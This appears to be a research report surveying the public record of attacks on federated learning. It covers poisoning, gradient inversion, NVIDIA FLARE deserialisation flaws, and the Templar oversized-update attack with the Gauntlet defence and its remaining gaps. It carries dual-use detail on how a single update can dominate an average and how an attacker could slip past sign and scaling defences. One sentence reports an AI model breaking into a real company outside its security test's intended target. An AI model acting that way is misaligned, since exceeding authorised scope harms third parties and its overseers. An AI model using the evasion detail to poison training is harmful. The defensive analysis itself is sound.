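# Attacks on Federated Learning Systems in Use: The Public Record and Its Gaps

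## Federated learning and what would count as a recorded attack

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change, and a central computer merges the changes into a new version. Google researchers named the method in 2016 with phones in mind, because the words people type and the photos they take would make good training data but are private. The model in Google's phone keyboard is now trained this way, and so are some models in banking.

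Researchers have broken federated learning many times in experiments. They have damaged the shared model by sending it corrupted changes and rebuilt pictures and sentences from changes that look like meaningless numbers. Hostile attacks on real systems are much harder to find. Four queries on 6 December 2026 (two on the preprint server arXiv, one on the open web, one on news coverage) found no attack on a named federated system in production. Four queries are too few to rely on, and the finding needs a harder test. The nearest case is an attack on Templar, a training run that anyone could join. Templar is not federated learning in the strict sense because its participants do not bring their own private data.

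Incidents involving corrupted training data may get little press coverage in any setting. According to *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, an undated post from the Finnish security company F-Secure, there had been almost no high-profile media stories about major incidents of that kind.

### One round of training

A client is a device or organisation that trains on its own data. The server is the party that collects the clients' work and maintains the shared model, known as the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure that most systems still follow, federated averaging. It runs in rounds:

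1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each one the current global model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client works out the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. This difference is its update, and the client sends it to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model.

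In symbols,

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i$$

where $G_t$ is the global model after round $t$, $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, $n_i$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in the round.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Value after local training | Update | Weight | Contribution |
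|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| B | 300 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| C | 600 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 | +0.12 |

The contributions add up to 0.14, so the new global model is 2.14. Client A moved furthest but has little effect on the result because it holds the least data. For a real model, the server repeats this sum for every parameter. One small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters.

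The averaging depends on every client starting from the same values. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the result performed poorly, but when both had started from the same values, the average did better than either network alone.

### Phones and banks

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other consumer devices. There may be a few thousand or billions of them, and the server selects only a small fraction for each round. The usual example is Google's Gboard keyboard, which trains its next-word prediction model this way. A phone typically joins only while it is charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and it may drop out partway through a round. The company that runs the server does not know the phone's owner.

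Cross-silo federated learning joins a small number of known organisations, up to about a hundred, all of which take part in every round. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, uses it to predict credit risk. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which gives these ranges, points out that such clients sign contracts with one another and have professionals to maintain their software. An attacker needs only a phone to pose as a client in a cross-device system, but in a cross-silo system would need control of a participating organisation, such as a bank, or at least somebody inside one.

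### Poisoning and reconstruction

Poisoning means corrupting what clients contribute in order to damage or steer the global model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training data and lets the client's own software compute the update as usual. The crudest method is to swap correct labels for wrong ones. In model poisoning, the attacker takes control of the software and writes the update directly.

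Model poisoning is the more powerful method, because the attacker can send numbers that no dataset would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient (the slope that training follows) is always 0 or 1, so a data poisoner can never make it 7, but a model poisoner can simply report 7. In the three-client example, client A could report −10 instead of +0.5. Even though client A's weight is only a tenth, the global model would end the round at 1.09 instead of 2.14.

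An attacker can tamper with data through ordinary use of a phone, but must defeat the phone's security to rewrite updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore estimate that an attacker could in practice compromise at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They based these figures on surveys and conversations with specialists, so the figures are informed guesses and could be much too high or too low.

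Attackers can use either method for untargeted poisoning, which makes the model worse on inputs in general, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs that the attacker has chosen, such as pictures of cars with stripes in the background. Backdoors are harder to notice, but according to the attack taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, most of them fade if the compromised clients do not regularly take part in training. Regular participation is difficult to arrange when the server chooses clients at random. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate that if the server draws a tenth of the clients each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in five particular rounds.

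A gradient inversion attack reconstructs the training data from the update rather than damaging the model. In the basic method, the attacker starts from a random input, computes the update that input would have caused, compares it with the real update, adjusts the input, and repeats until the two updates match. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces the progress of such methods from single examples to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to text.

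McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to their original paper that if a simple model has one input per word, the non-zero entries in the update show exactly which words the user has typed. Images in modern networks are much harder to recover. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that reconstruction is improbable even from an update computed on one picture. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning, so they have a stake in that conclusion. Their result also covers only images and only an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but studies everything it receives.

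Who can do what depends mostly on who sees the updates and who writes them:

| | A client | The server | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes, with its own data | No, it holds no client data | Yes, by feeding false data to honest clients |
| Model poisoning | Yes, with control of the training software | Has no need to: it can change the global model directly | Only after breaking into a client |
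| Gradient inversion | Rarely: it sees the merged model, not other clients' updates | Yes, if it sees single updates | Only by intercepting updates or breaking into the server |

The client and outsider entries for poisoning match the division in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), which classes data poisoning as open to both insiders and outsiders, and model poisoning as an insider attack. Anyone who can carry out either kind of poisoning can aim for general damage or a backdoor.

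An outsider can also try to extract training data from the finished model. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* rightly treats this as a separate class of attack, because it also works on models that a company trained in the ordinary way on its own servers. Such a leak therefore reveals little about federated learning in particular.

### Three defences

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel out in the sum. In the example above, the server would learn that the updates, each multiplied by its client's number of examples, total 140. It would divide that total by 1,000 examples to get 0.14, without learning what client A sent.

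Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. A system usually meets this limit by clipping each update to a maximum size and adding random noise. A number called epsilon measures the limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. NIST warns that practitioners often use large values to keep their results accurate. The 2020 US Census release, for example, used 19.61.

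Norm bounding scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.5, client A's −10 shrinks to −0.5. The round then ends at 2.04, compared with 2.14 if client A were honest, so the attacker still moves the model, but much less than without the limit.

These defences get in each other's way. A server cannot measure an update that it cannot see, so combining norm bounding with secure aggregation takes extra cryptography to prove that each hidden update is within the limit. Many software packages offer neither secure aggregation nor protection against poisoning. In a table of nine industry platforms compiled by Chen and colleagues, five lack secure aggregation and seven list no security guarantee against poisoning. (The table describes what the packages provide. A company that builds on one may well add protections of its own.)

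### The test

A recorded attack is a hostile act against a named federated learning system in production, with a date and evidence that others can check. Each part of this definition excludes something that could be mistaken for an attack.

Anyone checking a claim needs a name to ask the operator what happened, and a date to compare the claim with logs or tell whether two accounts describe the same event. "Hospitals have suffered poisoning" gives neither. Production use means the system was training a model for real users or real business at the time of the attack. A pilot on public data does not qualify, even if a hospital runs it.

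Hostility is the hardest condition to establish. McMahan and colleagues list clients that send corrupted updates among the ordinary problems of a deployed system, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server cannot distinguish untargeted poisoning from an arbitrary failure. A strange update therefore counts as hostile only if there is evidence of intent, such as a confession, a payment, a pattern across accounts that no bug would produce, or an investigator's account of how the intruder got in. The act must also lack the operator's permission.

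The evidence can be, for example, an operator's own report of the incident, court papers or public transaction records, but someone other than the person making the claim must be able to examine it.

This test is demanding but can be met. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users poisoned it through conversation, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The case involved a named system, a known date, real users, hostile participants and plenty of public evidence. It fails the test only because Tay was not federated, as Microsoft's own systems received the users' messages. An attack that an operator caught and kept quiet would also fail, even though it happened.

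### Weaker grades of evidence

Most of what people know about attacks on federated learning falls short of this standard, in different ways. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, faces the same problem in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack that the defender has commissioned) or another demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The scale is a good starting point for federated learning, but covering the public record also requires one grade for software flaws and another for attacks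 on neighbouring systems.

The weakest grade is an experiment on a copy or a simulation. It shows that an attack can work under conditions the researcher chose, which often favor the attacker. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Controlling a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean controlling 250 million phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard, but Chen and colleagues, all at Chinese universities, reached a similar view five years later. When they re-ran published attacks under more practical conditions, several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Headlines can make an experiment sound like an incident. Antipov (2026), in *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа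 к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts could be read without access to the originals"), reported on an algorithm that recovers private sentences from model updates, but this does not establish that anybody has used such an attack on a deployed system.

An authorised test comes closer, because the target is a real system or something built to resemble one. It can show that a defence fails in practice. But the testers have permission, often have inside knowledge, and normally stop before hurting anyone, so the test does not show whether a hostile party would want to attack or could get the same access.

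A software flaw with no known exploitation is usually well documented, with a named product, a date, a technical description and a fix, but it has no known attacker. It may also have no victim, since a flaw in a federated learning package matters only where an organisation runs the affected version in an exposed way. The flaw may also be an ordinary one that lets an intruder run commands on the server, which would be serious but would reveal little about poisoning or gradient inversion.

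The strongest of the four grades is a hostile attack on a closely related system. The attacker, motive and damage are all real, but the system lacks some feature of federated learning. Templar belongs in this grade. Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the real poisoning cases that NIST listed in March 2025, also belong here, though they are more distantly related and none was federated. All three kept learning from material that strangers sent in, as a cross-device system does. The Gmail attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain the filter so that other malicious messages would get past it. They only needed to be able to send email, whereas someone who wants to poison a phone keyboard's updates directly has to take over phones first.

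## What incident registers, security advisories and published claims show

A wider search, up to 6 December 2026, also found no recorded attack. It covered two registers of AI incidents, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the security advisories for NVIDIA FLARE (a federated learning package) and four publications that appear to describe real attacks.

The search still has large gaps. It included no queries in Chinese and no news search limited to 2025 and 2026, and it did not cover the advisories for Flower and FATE, two other federated learning packages. The lack of Chinese queries is probably the most serious gap, because WeBank, which started FATE, runs federated learning in its own business.

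| Place | What the search covered | Result | What the place leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Web query on 6 December 2026: "AI Incident Database federated learning attack incident" | No federated incident | Attacks that nobody made public, and most attacks that a built-in defence stopped |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case studies AML.CS0042 to AML.CS0066, in the July 2026 release | 25 cases, none federated | Attacks with no published account |
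| NIST AI 100-2 | The section on real-world poisoning in the March 2025 edition | Three cases, none federated | Anything after March 2025; it gives examples and is not a register |
| News | One query in English on 6 December 2026 | No attack on a named federated system | Attacks that no journalist heard of |
| NVIDIA FLARE advisories | Flaws from 2022 and 2026, with exploitation status for one of them up to 6 May 2026 | Serious flaws, no report of exploitation | Which organisations ran the affected versions |
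| Flower and FATE advisories | Nothing yet | Unknown | |
| Chinese-language news and registers | Nothing yet | Unknown | |

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm in which an AI system played a part. It held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) described the ambiguities its editors face, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By late 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed an incident numbered 1793. (The true total may be somewhat lower, because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers.)

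The AI Incident Database includes security events once somebody discloses them, so a disclosed attack on a federated system would fit there. For example, its *AI agent system developers* page lists a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reportedly broke into a real company during a security test because the company's web domain matched that of a fictional target.

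The query in the table used a general web search engine, which could easily miss an entry. A better check would be to download the database's export and search the full text for "federated", "Gboard", "WeBank" and "FLARE", then check the live site for entries newer than the export.

Even a perfect search of the AI Incident Database would miss some attacks because of how its editors define an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A hazard that has not yet led to such an event is classed as an "issue".

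The rule on near harm is the awkward one for federated learning because it usually excludes attacks that a system's own defences stop. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is a near harm because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not. By the same reasoning, a poisoned update that norm bounding shrinks until it has no effect would normally be left out of the database, while one that an engineer noticed and removed could be included. As an operator's automatic defences improve, the database will therefore contain fewer of the attacks on that operator.

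Incident registers would also tend to leave out two other kinds of attack. If the company running a server reconstructs a client's data and tells nobody, the editors have no public document to work from. If an intruder breaks into a federated learning server just to steal ordinary files, the AI system may not count as part of the cause, because the same theft might have happened on any other server.

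The database can also include false claims, because it records public allegations of harm and its editors do not rule on whether each one is true. An entry about a federated system would be a very good lead, but someone would still have to check the attached reports against the test for a recorded attack.

Weaknesses in AI models are often well known even though nobody knows whether anyone has exploited them in practice, and federated learning is an extreme case. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, describes this general problem and therefore argues that incident reports should give more context about the exploit itself.

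### MITRE's case studies

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which grades evidence from "feasible" to "realized", also contains numbered case studies, each labelled "Incident" for a hostile act or "Exercise" for a demonstration. The July 2026 release includes 25 case studies added since December 2025 (AML.CS0042 to AML.CS0066), none of which concerns federated learning.

Seven of the 25 are incidents, and the other 18 are researchers' demonstrations. The incidents include malware that received commands through OpenAI's API, a fake version of an email tool that copied every message to the attacker, and a campaign in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. None of the seven involved an attacker tampering with the training of the victim's model.

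All seven entries name the organisation that reported the incident, such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business or Ukraine's computer emergency response team. If an operator kept an attack to itself, MITRE would have nothing to write up. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) also describes a private channel, AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymised reports. Those reports could include an attack on a federated system, but an anonymised report would not pass the test because it would not name the system.

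The 42 older case studies, AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0041, still need checking. They may be more relevant than the recent ones, which mostly concern chatbots and AI agents, because they include the poisoning of VirusTotal. MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as one text file, so it is easy to search for the word "federated".

The attack on Templar, the open training run, is not among the 25 either. Unless an older entry covers it, ATLAS omits a well-documented attack on distributed training, so the lack of a federated case there is fairly weak evidence that none happened.

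### NIST's taxonomy, the news and Chinese sources

In March 2025, NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no later edition.

NIST observes in one section of the document that researchers designed most model poisoning attacks for federated learning. The next section covers poisoning in the real world, and its only cases are the familiar ones of Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. None of them involved federated learning.

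NIST attributes the shortage of real cases to the difficulty of gaining control over the training process, which poisoning requires. That explanation is convincing for a company that trains a model on its own servers with data it has chosen, but less so for federated learning, which gives every client a little control over training by design. The harder part for a federated attacker is getting enough control to affect the model significantly.

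The three cases should not be treated as a complete list. NIST cites one source for both Tay and Gmail, and cites ATLAS for VirusTotal. Because NIST's document relies partly on ATLAS, finding no federated case in either is weaker evidence than two independent negative results would be.

The evidence from the news is thinner still, since it comes from one query in English. The OECD's incident monitor would not help much. It draws on news articles from outside outlets, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so an attack that never reached the press could not appear in it. A proper news search would cover each year separately and combine "federated learning" with words that reporters and companies use for incidents, such as "breach", "sabotage", "compromised" and "malicious participant". Searching for "poisoning", the researchers' term, mostly brings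 up their papers.

A search of Chinese sources could start with 联邦学习 (federated learning), combined in turn with 投毒攻击 (poisoning attack), 安全事件 (security incident) and 漏洞 (software flaw). Each query could then be repeated with 微众银行 (WeBank) and with FATE. This report's search found Chinese material only once, by accident. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a copy of an NVIDIA notice on a site that collects security advisories, links to three entries about FLARE in CNNVD, a Chinese national database of software flaws. The entries cover flaws rather than attacks, but they show that flaws in federated learning software reach Chinese registers. They carry the same date as NVIDIA's notice.

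### A serious flaw in NVIDIA FLARE

Companies and hospitals can use FLARE to set up a federated system without writing the communication software themselves. On 28 April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in it, all fixed in version 2.7.2. The one most worth working through has the identifier CVE-2026-24186. (CVE numbers are the standard public labels for software flaws.) It involves unsafe deserialisation, which works roughly like this:

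1. A program cannot send an update over a network as it sits in memory. It first packs the update into a string of bytes, which is serialisation, and the receiving program unpacks the bytes again, which is deserialisation.
2. Some packing formats allow the bytes to contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a format built into the programming language Python, lets them name a function for the receiver to run while it unpacks. This is convenient for sending complicated objects.
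3. An attacker writes a message that names a harmful function, such as one that runs a command on the operating system.
4. The receiving machine runs that command as part of unpacking.

In a federated system, the fourth step happens before the server has an update to check. Norm bounding and other checks on an update's size or direction offer no protection, because they run on numbers the server has already unpacked.

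*CVE-2026-24186* (CVE Program, 2026) describes a flaw in FOBS, the component that packs FLARE's messages. The flaw affects all FLARE versions before 2.7.2 on Linux and macOS, and a malicious message might let its sender run code. The severity score is 8.8 out of 10. The attacker needs an account with low privileges, but the attack is simple, works over a network and requires no action from another user. The possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated high in each case.

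That last condition matters a lot in cross-silo federated learning, because every participating hospital or bank would presumably have an account, while a stranger on the internet would not. The attacker could be a dishonest employee of one participant, or someone who had broken into the participant with the worst security. If the server unpacks the message, the attacker could change the global model directly, switch off norm bounding and read any updates that secure aggregation does not hide. That would be far more powerful than sending a poisoned update, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

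A second flaw from the same day, CVE-2026-24178, does not require an account. It is in the part of the FLARE Dashboard that manages users and logins, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8. The first flaw scores 8.8 only because it requires an account; the other ratings behind the two scores are identical. It looks possible in principle to combine the flaws, using the Dashboard to get an account and FOBS to run code, but none of the advisories describes anyone doing so.

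FLARE had the same kind of weakness four years earlier. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists two flaws from 2022 that come from FLARE's use of pickle. *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) concerns how FLARE sent the credentials its machines use to prove their identity, and *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) concerns unsafe unpacking more generally.

| Identifier | Published | Weakness | Affected versions | Account needed | Severity |
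|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-31604 | 1 July 2022 | Credentials sent using pickle | Before 2.1.2 | No | 9.8 |
| CVE-2022-34668 | 29 August 2022 | Unsafe unpacking with pickle | Before 2.1.4 | No | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-24178 | 28 April 2026 | Authorisation bypass in the Dashboard | Before 2.7.2 | No | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-24186 | 28 April 2026 | Unsafe unpacking in FOBS | Before 2.7.2 | Yes | 8.8 |

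### Whether anyone exploited the flaws

In the days after CVE-2026-24186 was disclosed, nobody was known to have exploited it. On 29 April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its assessment to the CVE Program's record. It marked exploitation as "none" and the technical impact as "total", meaning that a successful attacker would control the software completely. It also judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack.

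CISA also keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists a flaw only when there is evidence that someone has exploited it. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an automated analysis dated 28 April, reported that this flaw was not in the catalogue. It put the probability of exploitation within 30 days at 0.1%, using a standard forecasting system called EPSS. On 6 May, Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) listed no public exploit (ready-made attack code that anyone could download).

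All of this evidence dates from the first nine days, a short time for an attacker to work out the flaw, find an organisation still running an old version, get an account there and be caught. It would not include an attack in, say, July 2026. Anyone repeating the search should look up all the identifiers in the current version of CISA's catalogue.

The 2022 flaws are probably the better place to look for a real attack, because attackers have had more than four years to exploit them and needed no account. They also have public material to work from, since a Vulners entry on FLARE's unsafe use of pickle links to a page about the flaw on Packet Storm, where security researchers publish exploits. The entry gives an EPSS probability of 0.3%, which is small but higher than for about 70% of the flaws EPSS scores. Neither INCIBE's entries nor the Vulners entry mentions an actual attack, but such entries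 mainly describe the flaw and would not necessarily be updated if an attack came to light.

Even a confirmed break-in might have nothing to do with the model, since criminals break into all kinds of servers to mine cryptocurrency or demand a ransom. Such a break-in would still count as a recorded attack if the target was a named system in production.

### Claims of real attacks

None of the four publications below credibly documents a real attack on a federated system, although they give the impression that such attacks have already happened.

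The most dramatic account is a fictional story set in 2051, on a web page titled *When Federated AI Learning Went Rogue (Billions of Phones Trained Evil Model)*. It includes the kind of detail found in an incident report. Attackers poison 3.4 million of 3.4 billion devices, the attack lasts 100,000 rounds, and the operator spends 18 months and $2.1 billion retraining the model. The page also mentions Gboard and Apple's Siri as present-day systems with the same weaknesses.

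cph-sec's *Federated Learning Attacks*, a chapter in an online handbook for security testers, needs more careful reading. It has a section called "Case Studies and Real-World Examples", which contains two cases. In the first, ten hospitals jointly train a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays. Two of them plant a backdoor, accuracy falls from 87% to 52%, and the others notice after 15 rounds and go back to an earlier version. In the second, somebody reconstructs 78% of the transaction details from the updates of five banks. The handbook clearly labels both cases as hypothetical, despite the title of the section.

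The hospital case also has inconsistencies. The handbook gives the share of incorrect diagnoses as 35%, but a model with 52% accuracy gets 48% wrong. The 35 is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points. The attack is supposedly a backdoor triggered by a small patch in the corner of the image, but untargeted poisoning is a more likely cause of a collapse in overall accuracy.

The sources that cph-sec cites for both cases are experiments. For the hospitals, it cites a 2020 paper by Fang and colleagues on poisoning federated models, and for the banks, a 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues on gradient inversion. According to the handbook, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images. The handbook gives no source for the figure of 78% of transaction details. The timeline of the hospital case has separate entries for the poisoning, the discovery and the response, so readers could easily mistake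 it for a record of a real attack if someone copied it without the case's warning label.

The phrase "known attack" can cause a similar confusion, because in this field it usually means a published method and doesn't imply that there was a victim. NIST's post *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, written with a British government centre and dated 24 January 2024 in the British copy, summarises "known attacks". The post makes clear that all of its examples come from research papers. Hitaj and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct handwritten digits from updates, and Zhu and colleagues recovered nearly perfect copies of training images from updates to four different models. In the remaining examples, researchers extracted data from finished models, including an image generator and the language model GPT-2.

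The hardest claim to interpret is in an academic survey. *A Review of Federated Learning Attacks* (Zakaria and Khalid, 2025) states that adversaries "now deploy" approaches that combine several kinds of attack, such as poisoning by many coordinated clients and gradient inversion with the help of generative models. These adversaries appear to be other researchers, though the wording suggests attacks seen in practice. The survey attributes the claim to "contemporary studies", and its table of attack types cites "representative studies" for each type, with only one for the combined attacks.

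Zakaria and Khalid searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore, three databases of academic and technical publications, and kept only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2020 to 2025. These criteria would have excluded an operator's incident report, a court filing or a Chinese news story, even if it described exactly the attack they had in mind.

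## The Christmas Day attack on the Templar training run

Templar trained language models on its participants' computers. It ran as subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain network whose numbered projects, called subnets, pay people in cryptocurrency for AI work. Anyone with suitable hardware could join anonymously and without approval, an arrangement usually called permissionless training. Participants trained the shared model for a short period, published their updates and earned tokens according to how much the updates helped.

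An attacker could reach Templar's model just by signing up, without taking over phones or getting inside a bank. If poisoning happens outside experiments, it should turn up first in a system like this.

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the subnet, reports that someone discovered on Christmas Day that they could disrupt the entire subnet by sending updates with very large values. The developers stayed awake for 48 hours fixing the problem, and stronger defences followed. The account is only five short sentences long and omits the year, the attacker's name or account number, the number of bad updates and their effect on the model.

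### Which Christmas, and who else reported it

The attack very probably happened on Christmas Day 2024. *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets* (Kassab and Bloomberg, 2024) records that Templar's team registered subnet 3 on 31 October 2024 and was training a model with 1.2 billion parameters by 9 December. The guide describes a model of that size as finished and one with 8 billion parameters as next. According to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, the team had already run models of up to 8 billion parameters when it launched a much larger one on 12 September 2025. The only Christmas between the registration and that launch was in 2024. The inference would fail if someone added the passage about the attack later without updating the rest of the guide.

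A search up to 6 December 2026 found no account of the event by the developers. The closest they came was *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Templar's defences. It discusses a participant who deliberately sends an enormous update, but only as an example of what could go wrong, and it does not mention Christmas.

The trade press adds little. TAO Times, a weekly Bittensor newsletter, does not mention the attack in the free part of its issue for that week, *Huge Validator Acquisition* (2024), or for the week after, *Dynamic Has Been Achieved Internally*. The rest of each issue is for subscribers. In March 2026, TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF* reported the recollections of Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, and Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves. According to the article,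 participants in Templar's early days were free to "experiment, attack, or optimize" in unexpected ways, and Dare summed up the lesson as "Don't fight your miners" (miners are Bittensor's paid participants). This makes an attack in late 2024 more believable, but the article does not describe a particular one.

The best remaining source is probably the history of Templar's public code, which still needs checking. If the developers spent two days on a repair, the history should include a change dated between 25 and 28 December 2024 that rescales, limits or rejects updates by size. A machine-written summary of one core developer's work, published on Exceeds AI, lists better saving of model copies and automated storage management for December 2024. A team might well make both changes after losing a training run, but teams also make them as routine improvements.

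### How one large update takes over an average

Templar later combined 15 updates per round and gave them equal weight. Suppose 14 honest participants each want to raise a parameter by 0.01, and the fifteenth sends a value 1,000 times as large in the opposite direction.

| Fifteenth update | Average of all 15 | Attacker's share of the total size |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: +0.01 | +0.01 | No attacker |
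| Oversized: −10 | −0.657 | 98.6% |
| Oversized, then scaled to normal size: −0.01 | +0.0087 | 6.7% |

In the second row, the parameter moves about 66 times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. If the same thing happened to all 1.2 billion parameters, a single round would probably wreck the model. Adding honest participants would not help much, because even among 100 updates, the bad one would account for 91% of the total size.

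In the third row, the system scales every update to the same overall size before averaging. The attacker has one fifteenth of the total weight, like everyone else, and the parameter moves in the right direction at 87% of its normal speed. This scaling is stricter than norm bounding, which shrinks only the updates that exceed a limit.

The 15 equal weights come from the design that Lidin and colleagues published in 2025, but the version running at Christmas may have been different. Sixteen days before Christmas, Kassab and Bloomberg described a system in which participants continuously uploaded random slices of the model, while validators (participants who deposit tokens and judge the others' work) computed their own gradients and compared them with the uploads. It is unknown how many updates that version averaged or how it weighted them, but any plain average has the same weakness.

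### How Gauntlet scores updates

Gauntlet is Templar's system for deciding which updates to use and whom to pay. Each round lasted 84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor. Each participant received a portion of public text, trained on it, and uploaded an update (Templar's developers call it a pseudo-gradient) to cloud storage that everyone could read. A validator then scored the updates.

The main test measures whether an update makes the model better. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The validator computes

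$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\,\Delta)$$

where $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta$ is the participant's update, $\beta$ is a small step size and $L$ is the loss on a random sample of the training text. If the loss is 3.000 before the update and 2.998 after it, the score is +0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score.

Lidin and colleagues found that these scores fluctuated from round to round, even for a participant who changed nothing. The ranking within a round was more reliable, so the validator compares a few participants at a time, five per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, and feeds their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Each participant builds up a rating over many rounds.

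A second test checks whether participants did their own work. The validator measures how much an update improves the model on the text assigned to that participant and how much on other text. If the participant trained on the assigned text, the update should usually improve the model more on that text. The validator records +1 when it does and −1 when the reverse happens, and keeps a running average. This average ends up above zero for honest participants and around zero for those who ignored their assigned text. The final score is the average multiplied by the OpenSkill rating, so a participant who skips the assigned work scores close to zero even with a high rating.

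The validator also runs quick checks for lateness, missing files, wrong formats and copies of the model that have drifted more than about three steps from its own. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row leave 24% of it.

The 15 participants with the highest scores get a weight of 1/15 each, and everyone else gets zero. Gauntlet then combines their updates in three steps:

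1. It divides each update by its own overall size, so that all 15 are equally large.
2. It averages them.
3. It keeps only the sign of the average for each parameter, plus or minus, and moves every parameter by the same small amount in that direction.

The last step turns training into something like a vote on each parameter. If eight equally strong updates would raise a parameter and six would lower it, a single saboteur can only narrow the vote to eight against seven, and the parameter still rises.

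Scaling and the sign step each block an attack that the other allows. With the sign step alone, an attacker could not move any parameter further than one normal step, but an update 1,000 times too large would still decide the direction of every parameter. With scaling alone, an attacker could concentrate the permitted size in a few parameters and move those a long way. Suppose the 14 honest updates agree completely and spread their size evenly over the model. An attacker facing both defences can still override them on about one parameter in 196, which is 14 squared. (This ignores the compression that Templar applies to updates.) The sign step limits the damage to each of those parameters to one ordinary step in the wrong direction. Real updates disagree considerably, so an attacker could reverse more parameters than this, but would still have to continue the attack for many rounds.

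### The weakness that remains

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update may affect the model before Gauntlet can lower its sender's score. With 15 participants, a validator that compares five per round would test each one in a third of rounds on average, and less often if there were more participants. The quick checks cover all of the current top 15, but only for timing, format and synchronisation. A participant could do good work until it reached the top group and then send a corrupted update on time and in the correct format.

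The loss test may also be a poor defence against the method used at Christmas. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates will often get poor loss scores. But in their pseudocode, the validator applies the sign step to an update before testing it, which discards the update's size. An honest update multiplied by 1,000 would therefore get the same score as the original. If the running system followed the pseudocode, its protection against oversized updates came almost entirely from scaling.

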